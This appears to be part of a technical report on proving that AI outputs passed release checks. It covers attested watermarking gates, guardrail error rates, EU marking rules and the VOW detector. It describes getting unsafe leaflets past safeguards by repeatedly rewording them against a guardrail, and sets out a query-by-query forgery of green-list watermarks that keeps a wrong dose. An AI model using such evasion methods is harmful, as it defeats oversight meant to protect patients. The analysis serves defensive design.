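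Methods that need less computation check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to the record of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and, on request, reveals a small part of it, including some of the weights. The client verifies that part in about 12 milliseconds. Song's design keeps the weights hidden and checks random samples of the calculation that the provider actually ran. With its default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Those settings may be enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but for a dosing check a hospital would want stricter settings, which need more samples and more computation.

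### Giving an attested gate the marking key

An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof has to be sent alongside the leaflet, like a detached signature, so it is lost when someone copies and pastes only the leaflet's text. The attestation in the Telegram demonstration was about 6,500 characters long, more than three times the length of the warfarin leaflet, so no watermark could carry it.

An attested gate could get round this by holding the marking key. Nobody appears to have built such a gate for watermarks, so the following design is a combination of existing ideas:

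1. The hardware measures a gate program that contains the release check and the code that writes the mark.
2. The program generates a private marking key inside the enclave and never exports it.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the matching public key.
4. The program marks and releases a leaflet only if the leaflet passes the check.
5. The hospital verifies the attestation once. From then on, it tests each leaflet with the public key alone.

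KNOX comes closest to this design. It generates a signing key inside the enclave when it starts, and the hardware attestation covers the public key. Each signature then takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 4 milliseconds for a new hardware attestation. But KNOX uses the key to sign records of an agent's actions, not to mark text.

With such a gate, a valid mark would be evidence that the check ran, because the only program with the key releases marked text only after it passes the check. The gate could also reduce the risk from leaked drafts. If the model writes marked drafts inside the enclave and the measured code deletes the rejects, no engineer can copy a rejected draft into a bug report. The model would have to run in the enclave too, or the gate would have to add the mark by rewriting the text and then check the new version.

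The design needs a mark that the hospital can verify with a public key, but none of the published schemes suits a short leaflet. With a secret-key watermark, the detector would also have to run in an enclave and attest its answers, and the pharmacist would have to send it every leaflet.

If the key exists only in the enclave, it is lost when the machine restarts, and a provider with 100 servers would have 100 keys. The provider could instead use a key service that gives the same key to every program with an approved measurement. But whoever controls the list of approved measurements could then add a program that marks outputs without checking them, so the hospital would need to see the list and every change to it.

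An attacker might also extract the key. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from KNOX's guarantees, and note that researchers have recently obtained secrets from enclaves by attaching equipment to a computer's memory. They accept that KNOX will not be secure against such attacks until manufacturers add defences. This is a problem for a release mark because the provider whose honesty is in question may own the building that houses the machine, and so have physical access to it.

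Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, take a different approach to combining evidence. They give signed metadata, a watermark and a zero-knowledge attestation a score *s*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢ each, and calculate

*L* = 1 − Π(1 − *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

This rule is unsuitable for approving outputs because strong evidence of one kind can make up for the absence of another. If every weight is 0.8, a leaflet with perfect metadata and a perfect watermark but no proof that any check ran still scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

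### How many unsafe outputs still pass

Even a perfect proof that the check ran leaves the check's own mistakes in place. Llama Guard 3, which caught 54% of the unsafe examples in its test, passed 89% of the safe ones. Suppose that 1% of a provider's outputs are unsafe. Out of 10,000 outputs:

- 100 are unsafe, of which the classifier blocks 54 and passes 46.
- 9,900 are safe, of which it passes 8,811 and blocks 1,089.

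In total 8,857 outputs pass, and 46 of them are unsafe. That is 0.52%, so a pass cuts the risk roughly in half, from one in 100 to about one in 190. In general, if a fraction *u* of outputs is unsafe, and the check catches a fraction *c* of those and passes a fraction *s* of the safe ones, then

P(unsafe | pass) = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *u*)*s*).

The result depends heavily on *u*, which describes the outputs rather than the check.

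| Unsafe before the check | Unsafe among outputs that pass | Safe among outputs it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 65% |
| 22% | 13% | 42% |

Judging from the published rates, the mix in the test was close to that in the last row, which is why only 87% of the examples that Llama Guard labelled safe were safe. A provider could truthfully advertise 99.5% for the same classifier by quoting the result for outputs that were nearly all safe before the check. The hospital should therefore ask for *c* and *s*, measured on leaflets with known dosing errors, and estimate *u* itself. To reduce the unsafe share from 1% of all leaflets to 0.1% of those that pass, while still passing 89% of safe leaflets, a check would have to catch about 91% of the unsafe ones.

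Loki, the fact checker, caught 81% of false answers but passed only 61% of true ones. At those rates, if 1% of leaflets contained a false statement, about 0.3% of those that passed would contain one. The provider would also reject 39% of its accurate leaflets, or pay people to review them.

These calculations assume that nobody is trying to get a bad leaflet through. A supplier can keep rewording a rejected leaflet, and if each version independently had a 46% chance of passing, five attempts would usually be enough. Limiting resubmissions would help, but Jin and colleagues point out that a malicious developer can study an open guardrail and learn to defeat it. The supplier could test versions against such a guardrail on its own computer and submit only one that passes.

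Attackers would find it harder to practise against a secret classifier, and a zero-knowledge proof could still show that it ran. But outsiders could no longer measure its error rates themselves. An independent laboratory might test the classifier and publish its error rates and fingerprint together, so that the hospital could check that the proof refers to the same classifier.

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a filter with much less computing power than the model cannot catch every harmful request.

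### Why a pass needs a version and a date

Each version of a check has its own error rates. If the provider raises the highest acceptable score from 0.5 to 0.8, more unsafe leaflets get through, even though the classifier's name and the "pass" label stay the same. An update might also make the classifier better at detecting abuse but worse at detecting dosing errors.

A policy version should therefore identify everything that can change the verdict, including the code, the classifier's weights, the threshold, the list of rules and any instructions to a model that acts as judge. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the measurement identifies the code and settings, so it would stay the same if the outside company that runs Llama Guard replaced the model but kept its name. KNOX's hashes of the weights would reveal that change. Duddu and colleagues suggest that verifiers identify the judge by its hash, then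 test it on their own examples.

A pharmacist can't interpret a hash alone, so the provider could publish a table that links each version of the check, such as "Patient leaflets 4.2", to its measurement, weights and test results. If somebody found that version 4.1 missed errors in children's doses, the hospital could then stop accepting it.

The date matters because a correct verdict can become wrong even if the leaflet doesn't change. A leaflet that passed in September may omit a warfarin interaction that regulators announced in November. Loki judges claims by searching the web, so the same version of the check could give different verdicts on the same leaflet in different months. The date also affects how much to trust the proof. If, in March, researchers publish a way to extract keys from a chip, an attestation from April is weaker evidence than one from the previous year.

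Liu and Yu's signed records have an expiry time, and a hospital could set its own limit even if the provider set none. It might accept a pass for 12 months, or for less if the drug's official safety advice changed. Once the pass expired, the pharmacist would run the leaflet through the current check rather than assume it was unsafe.

A detached record can include the version and the date, but a watermark has very little room for them. In the signature-carrying scheme by Fairoze and colleagues, storing each in 16 bits would add 256 characters, at two bits per segment, to a mark that is already too long for the leaflet. The provider could instead change the marking key with every version and every month. With three versions in use and a 12-month limit, the hospital would then have to test each pasted leaflet against 36 keys, which would produce more false positives.

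## What the marks in use in 2026 let an outsider verify

None of the marks that large AI providers use in 2026 records whether an output passed its release checks. The providers introduced these marks, or extended them to more products, under a European rule about where content comes from. That rule explains much of what an outsider can and cannot verify with them.

### Article 50 and the code of practice

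Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted by United Nations University. The article exempts standard editing that does not substantially change what the user supplied, and systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply.

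The four qualities do not include resistance to forgery. A regulator could argue that a detector is unreliable if it accepts forged marks, but a provider could reply that its detector rarely errs on text without forged marks. The article also does not mention safety checks, and providers must mark an output whether or not it passed one.

The code of practice sets out the article's requirements as more detailed commitments. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, signing is voluntary, and the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. A company that does not sign must show in its own way that its marking is adequate, and may get more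 questions from the authorities.

Delbianco and colleagues list several commitments beyond the signed metadata and watermarks themselves. Signatories have to:

- test how reliable detection is for different lengths, subjects and expected uses
- test whether marks survive paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks
- make watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027
- offer detection results that people can download, with a digital signature

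Deliberate attacks could include forging a watermark as well as removing it, but the law firm PLMJ summarises the watermark requirement as a mark that is difficult to remove. A hospital needs a mark that is difficult to forge. Desmarais points out that there is no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark has to work.

A signed detection result would let the hospital prove later that the provider's detector had accepted a leaflet, but not that the result was correct.

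### Claude's text and files

Anthropic lists 19 Claude models that watermark their text. Six of the older ones may not do so reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how much word choice varies. A supplier that reduced the variation to keep its leaflets consistent might therefore receive unmarked text without realising it.

Anyone can use Anthropic's free Content Checker to look for a signed C2PA record in a file. The text detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output under the Act. A hospital that wants to test a supplier's leaflet does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

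According to Anthropic, a positive result means that the text "may have been processed by Claude". A person may have written it and asked Claude only to proofread or translate it. United Nations University infers that the mark's presence in such text depends on whether Claude rewrites the sentences, because a request that only changes the layout may produce no new words to mark. A supplier could write a leaflet with the wrong dose, ask Claude to correct the grammar, and get back a marked leaflet with the same wrong dose.

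### OpenAI's text, images and audio

OpenAI is rolling out textGrain in the European Union for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, on all plans. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024, after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use the service less.

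OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. For now, only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case can use its text detector. The detector reports whether it found OpenAI's mark, but does not identify the user or reveal the prompt.

OpenAI says its text watermark helps answer the question "Was this likely generated by an OpenAI model?" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex*, 2026). It also says that a positive result does not verify the text's accuracy or establish who is responsible for it (The Indian Express, *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*).

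OpenAI is more open with images and audio, which anyone can test on its public verification page. Its images carry a C2PA record and Google's SynthID watermark, and its audio carries SynthID. OpenAI warns that a positive result does not guarantee accuracy, legal ownership or proper context, or rule out later edits. The pharmacist would need to know that a leaflet is accurate and unedited, which this tool could not confirm even if it accepted text.

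### Google's SynthID Detector

On 6 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. It accepts 20 image, video and audio formats (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). It does not accept text, so the hospital could test a picture in a leaflet but not the dosing instructions.

The detector finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. A positive result means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. For video and audio, the detector also shows which segments carry the mark. Google says the detector may, in very rare cases, report a mark in a file that never had one, and that a negative result does not rule out AI use.

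Rijo found no published accuracy rates for the public detector. In a 2025 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, detected 99.72% of marks after the most damaging edits they tested, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method detected 83.37%. These figures come from Google's own tests. They measure how well the mark resists removal, not how hard it is to forge.

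### C2PA records and trust lists

A C2PA record contains a hash of a file's content and statements about the file, such as which tool created it and when. The company that made the file signs the record with its private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the company. Software verifies the hash and the signature, then checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a trust list.

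The trust list is needed because anyone can create a key, write "made by OpenAI" in a record and sign it. The signature would be valid, but no recognised issuer would have confirmed that the key belonged to OpenAI. With the list, the hospital relies on the issuer to have identified the company properly.

If a file's record has been removed, the software has nothing to verify, and the file looks like one that never had a record. A screenshot removes the record, and uploading or resizing the file can too, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI added SynthID to its images because a watermark can survive some of these changes, although it carries less information than the record.

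### An audit of commercial video services

Like the hospital, customers of video services want to verify how a file was made. Prices range from $0.13 to $1.17 a clip, and other versions of a model can cost 25% to 79% less than the premium one. A reseller could charge for the premium version and deliver a cheaper one.

Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies bought 605 clips from 19 models, for about $294, to examine what a buyer could prove from the delivered file (*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, 2026). Eighteen models attached some provenance metadata, but only one company, BytePlus, signed records that the researchers accepted as proof of the exact model version. They audited 187 clips from three versions of BytePlus's Seedance model, and all of them passed.

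The other records proved less. Clips from two versions of Grok named the same product, and each had a self-signed certificate. A clip from FLUX.3 identified the model but not the version. A clip from Runway's Gen-4.5 failed validation even though its certificate led back to an issuer on C2PA's list. Ten models used a Chinese metadata standard that the researchers could not verify without the companies' keys. The researchers bought only one clip each from nine of the models, so these results may not be typical.

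Even the Seedance records did not identify the customer's request or include a trusted timestamp, so a reseller could deliver an old clip with a valid record. The buyer could prove this only if the same signed identifier appeared in two clips it had paid for separately. In small tests, re-encoding a video or just moving it into a new container file made the record unverifiable.

The researchers then simulated dishonest deliveries. In 100 cases, a clip from a cheaper version arrived with its signed record intact, and they detected every substitution by comparing the record with the order. They found no false accusations among the honest clips they tested. They recommend that when a clip should have a signed record but arrives without a verifiable one, the buyer demand the original file under a contract that requires the reseller to pass it on. Their rule triggered this demand for all 1,020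 substitutes to which it applied. A hospital could put a similar clause in its contracts with leaflet suppliers.

Statistical evidence was much weaker. A classifier picked the right model out of six 83.9% of the time from the format of the raw files. Its accuracy fell to 45.3% after the researchers re-encoded every clip in the same way, which left fewer features to compare. They calculate that a buyer who audits 30 clips at a time would need to test 8,943 honest clips from each model without a false alarm before acting on an alarm from one clip. The buyer could then be 95% confident that the audits would falsely accuse no more than 1% of honest sellers.

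### Who should be able to run the detector

When only the provider can run the detector, the hospital has to send the provider the text and trust the answer. If a leaflet harmed a patient, the provider might want to deny that the leaflet had passed its release checks, and the hospital could not prove otherwise.

If the provider published a statistical watermark's key, anyone could write marked text. Even a public detector that returns only yes or no lets a forger test one draft after another. Researchers had analysed how such answers leak information long before language models existed. Google slows this testing by banning automated bulk checks and setting daily limits on its public detector.

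OpenAI also plans to release its watermarking technique as open source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Letting outsiders study the program need not help forgers much, because OpenAI can still keep its key secret.

A mark that contains a digital signature avoids the dilemma, because the public key does not help anyone sign. Such marks do not fit in short texts, so for those researchers have tried to make a secret-key detector more trustworthy.

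### VOW

In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a green-list watermark. The provider runs the detector without seeing the text, and the user can verify that the provider answered correctly. The watermark is designed for organisations that want to audit documents they already hold, such as internal reports.

Before using the watermark, the provider publishes a signed setup record. The record contains a public key that commits the provider to one secret marking key, *k*. It also fixes every detail of the test, including how to divide the text into tokens and what score counts as positive. In the same record, the provider declares which outputs of which system it will mark.

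The detector needs to know whether each token is green after the two tokens before it. Call such a group of three tokens *x*. To test a leaflet, the hospital's software and the provider do the following:

1. The software converts each *x* to a value *h*(*x*), raises it to a random secret power *r*, and sends *h*(*x*)^*r*. The calculation uses a special arithmetic in which this result reveals nothing about *x*.
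2. The provider raises the result to the power *k* and returns it, with a proof that it used the key from the setup record.
3. The software verifies the proof and removes *r*, which leaves *h*(*x*)^*k*.
4. It hashes this value to get a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, the token is green.
5. It counts the green tokens and calculates how often unmarked text would have at least as many.

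The provider learns how many groups the leaflet contains but not what they are. It can refuse to answer, but the chance that the software would accept a false answer is negligible. If the hospital saves the exchange, a court that also has the leaflet and the setup record could later reproduce the result without the provider's help.

Luan and colleagues tested VOW on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. With the false positive rate set at 1 in 100,000, the detector found 93.6% of marked 100-token texts and 99.4% of 200-token texts. It wrongly accepted six of a million unmarked texts. This mark is much stronger than the one OpenAI tested, though the two tests used different models and data.

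The stronger mark reduced quality. Perplexity rose from 5.10 to 6.71, and the model's scores fell from 81.1% to 78.0% on mathematics problems and from 54.9% to 50.0% on programming problems. A weaker setting reduced quality less, and the detector still found 98.7% of the marks in 200-token texts.

In the same study, the signature-carrying scheme by Fairoze and colleagues did far worse. Its mark was detectable in 97.4% of 1,000-token texts, but perplexity was 1,885 and the mathematics score was 1.4%. Fairoze and colleagues found no significant loss of quality in their own tests, so differences in set-up may explain much of this result.

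VOW needs only a modest amount of computation. To avoid checking the colour of every token in the vocabulary, the program draws a token from the model's own probabilities and keeps it if it is green. If the token is red, the program keeps it with probability exp(−δ), about 5% at the main setting, and otherwise draws again. This gives exactly the same probabilities as using a full green list and takes about two draws per token.

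| Measurement | Without a watermark | With VOW |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token, one text at a time | 25 ms | 31 ms |
| Time per token, 32 texts at once | 33 ms | 80 ms |
| Detection in 500 tokens, without network delays | – | 62 ms |
| Data sent for each detection | – | About 13.5 times the size of the text |

For the warfarin leaflet, the detector and the software would exchange about 27 kilobytes, which is less than a small photograph.

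Like other green-list marks, the VOW mark does not survive thorough rewriting. After a language model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector found fewer than 10% of them, even at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Whether the provider follows its declaration

The proof in VOW shows that the provider used the right key to answer a query, but not that it marked everything it declared or kept the key away from other systems. Luan and colleagues call keeping to the declaration "faithful marking" and say that assessing it usually requires a sample of the outputs the declaration covers.

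If the provider declares that it marks everything, an auditor can check this with a simple test of 300 requested texts. If all are marked, and the detector misses almost no marks, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider leaves fewer than about 1% of such texts unmarked.

A declaration that the provider marks only leaflets that passed its dosing check would be harder to test. The auditor could submit leaflets with known errors and see whether any came back marked. But if one did, the provider might have skipped the check, or the check might have missed the error. To find out which, the auditor would need to see the verdicts or run the same version of the check. The provider might also recognise the auditor's account and take more care with it. Sampling could still uncover widespread neglect, and it needs no special hardware.

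### Building a marked text from the detector's answers

VOW shows the user the colour of every token, which a forger can exploit. Luan and colleagues demonstrated this with a method that needs only the detector and an ordinary language model. At each position, the model ranks the most likely next tokens. The forger checks them in that order with the detector and keeps the first green one, or the most likely token if all of them are red.

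If half of all tokens are green, at least one of two candidates will be green 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). Choosing a green candidate whenever there is one therefore gives about 225 green tokens in a text with 300 scored tokens, more than the roughly 188 needed to pass at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The researchers built 1,000 texts for each row of the table.

| Tokens the forger may try at each position | Green tokens | Texts accepted | Queries per token | Perplexity |
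|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 1.7 | 7.8 |

The forgeries with two choices read almost as fluently as the provider's own marked texts, which had a perplexity of 5.2 in this test. Detectors for two older green-list schemes accepted 100% and 90.2% of the texts forged with the same method. The method should work on any green-list detector that lets a user infer individual colours, for example by comparing the scores of two texts that differ in one word.

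A supplier could adapt the method to keep a wrong dose. If it fixed 20 of the 300 tokens and chose between two candidates for each of the others, it would expect about 220 green tokens, still well above the threshold.

The provider could limit how often each customer uses the detector. In the simplest version of the attack, the forger sends about 450 tiny requests, which would look suspicious because an honest tester sends all 300 groups at once. But a forger can test several positions ahead in one request. Two choices at each of seven positions make 254 groups, which fit in a request of normal size. About 43 such requests would cover the whole leaflet. VOW hides the contents of each request, so the provider could not recognise the pattern from the words.

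Letting only hospitals and other trusted verifiers use the detector would be safer. The provider would again decide who gets access, but the verifiers would not have to trust the provider's answers. This would work only if no supplier could get access through a friend at a hospital.

### A certificate for the watermark

Delbianco and colleagues propose that a provider document how well its watermark performs before selling a product that uses it. Their framework consists of a certificate before release, a signed report for each detection, and regular recalibration afterwards. They call the evidence auditable because a regulator could repeat the measurements.

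A certificate could set out the following information:

| Information | Example for a leaflet |
|---|---|
| Whose mark it is | Provider, model or sampling version, and the period in which the key was in use |
| Which detector | Version of the program |
| Which content | English medical text of at least 400 tokens |
| Which edits | Up to 5% of words replaced |
| Which error rates | How often the detector wrongly attributes a text to the provider, and how often it wrongly rules the provider out |

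The last two errors have separate limits because they harm different people. The detector compares a text's score with two sets of examples, one marked and one unmarked. It reports that the watermark is supported if the score is unusual for unmarked text but normal for marked text, and that it is not supported in the opposite case. If the score fits both sets or neither, the result is inconclusive. The error limits hold only if the text resembles the examples, and a dishonest supplier can make sure that it doesn't.

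Delbianco and colleagues also show that providers can easily overstate how much editing a mark survives. Suppose each score depends on five tokens, as in their simulation, and a text is twice as long as the detector needs when nobody has edited it. A real detector has to average all the scores, including those damaged by editing, so the strength of the evidence falls with the square of the share that survives. The detector therefore stops working once an editor has replaced more than 6.7% of the tokens. A calculation that assumed the detector could discard the damaged scores would put the limit at 12.9%, the point at which half the scores are damaged.

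This certificate would describe how well the watermark works, not whether a leaflet passed a check. To certify its release check, a provider would have to add the policy version and the check's measured error rates.

### The deployed marks and the five claims

The table compares today's marks with the five claims that an approval mark would have to support. C2PA supports the first two best because it uses a digital signature. No provider connects any of these marks to a release check.

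| Claim | Claude's text watermark | OpenAI's text watermark | SynthID in images, video and audio | C2PA records in files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not chance | Likely, but Anthropic calls a positive result "not fully conclusive" | Target of 1 false positive in 100 | Likely, with false positives "very rare" according to Google | Yes, the chance of an accidental match is negligible |
| Only the key holder could have made the mark | Not assured, because the mark is statistical | Not assured, because the mark is statistical | Not assured, and one developer claims to have inserted the mark | Yes, if the signer is on a trust list and its key is secure |
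| The key holder marks only what passed the check | No, it marks text from all supported models | No, it marks eligible text whether or not it passed a check | No, it shows only the use of AI | No, it states only how the file was made |
| The content is what the gate checked | No, the mark can survive edits | No, the mark can survive edits | No, the mark can survive edits | Shows that the file is unchanged since signing, but not that a gate checked it |
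| The check was a good one | No check identified | No check identified | No check identified | No check identified |
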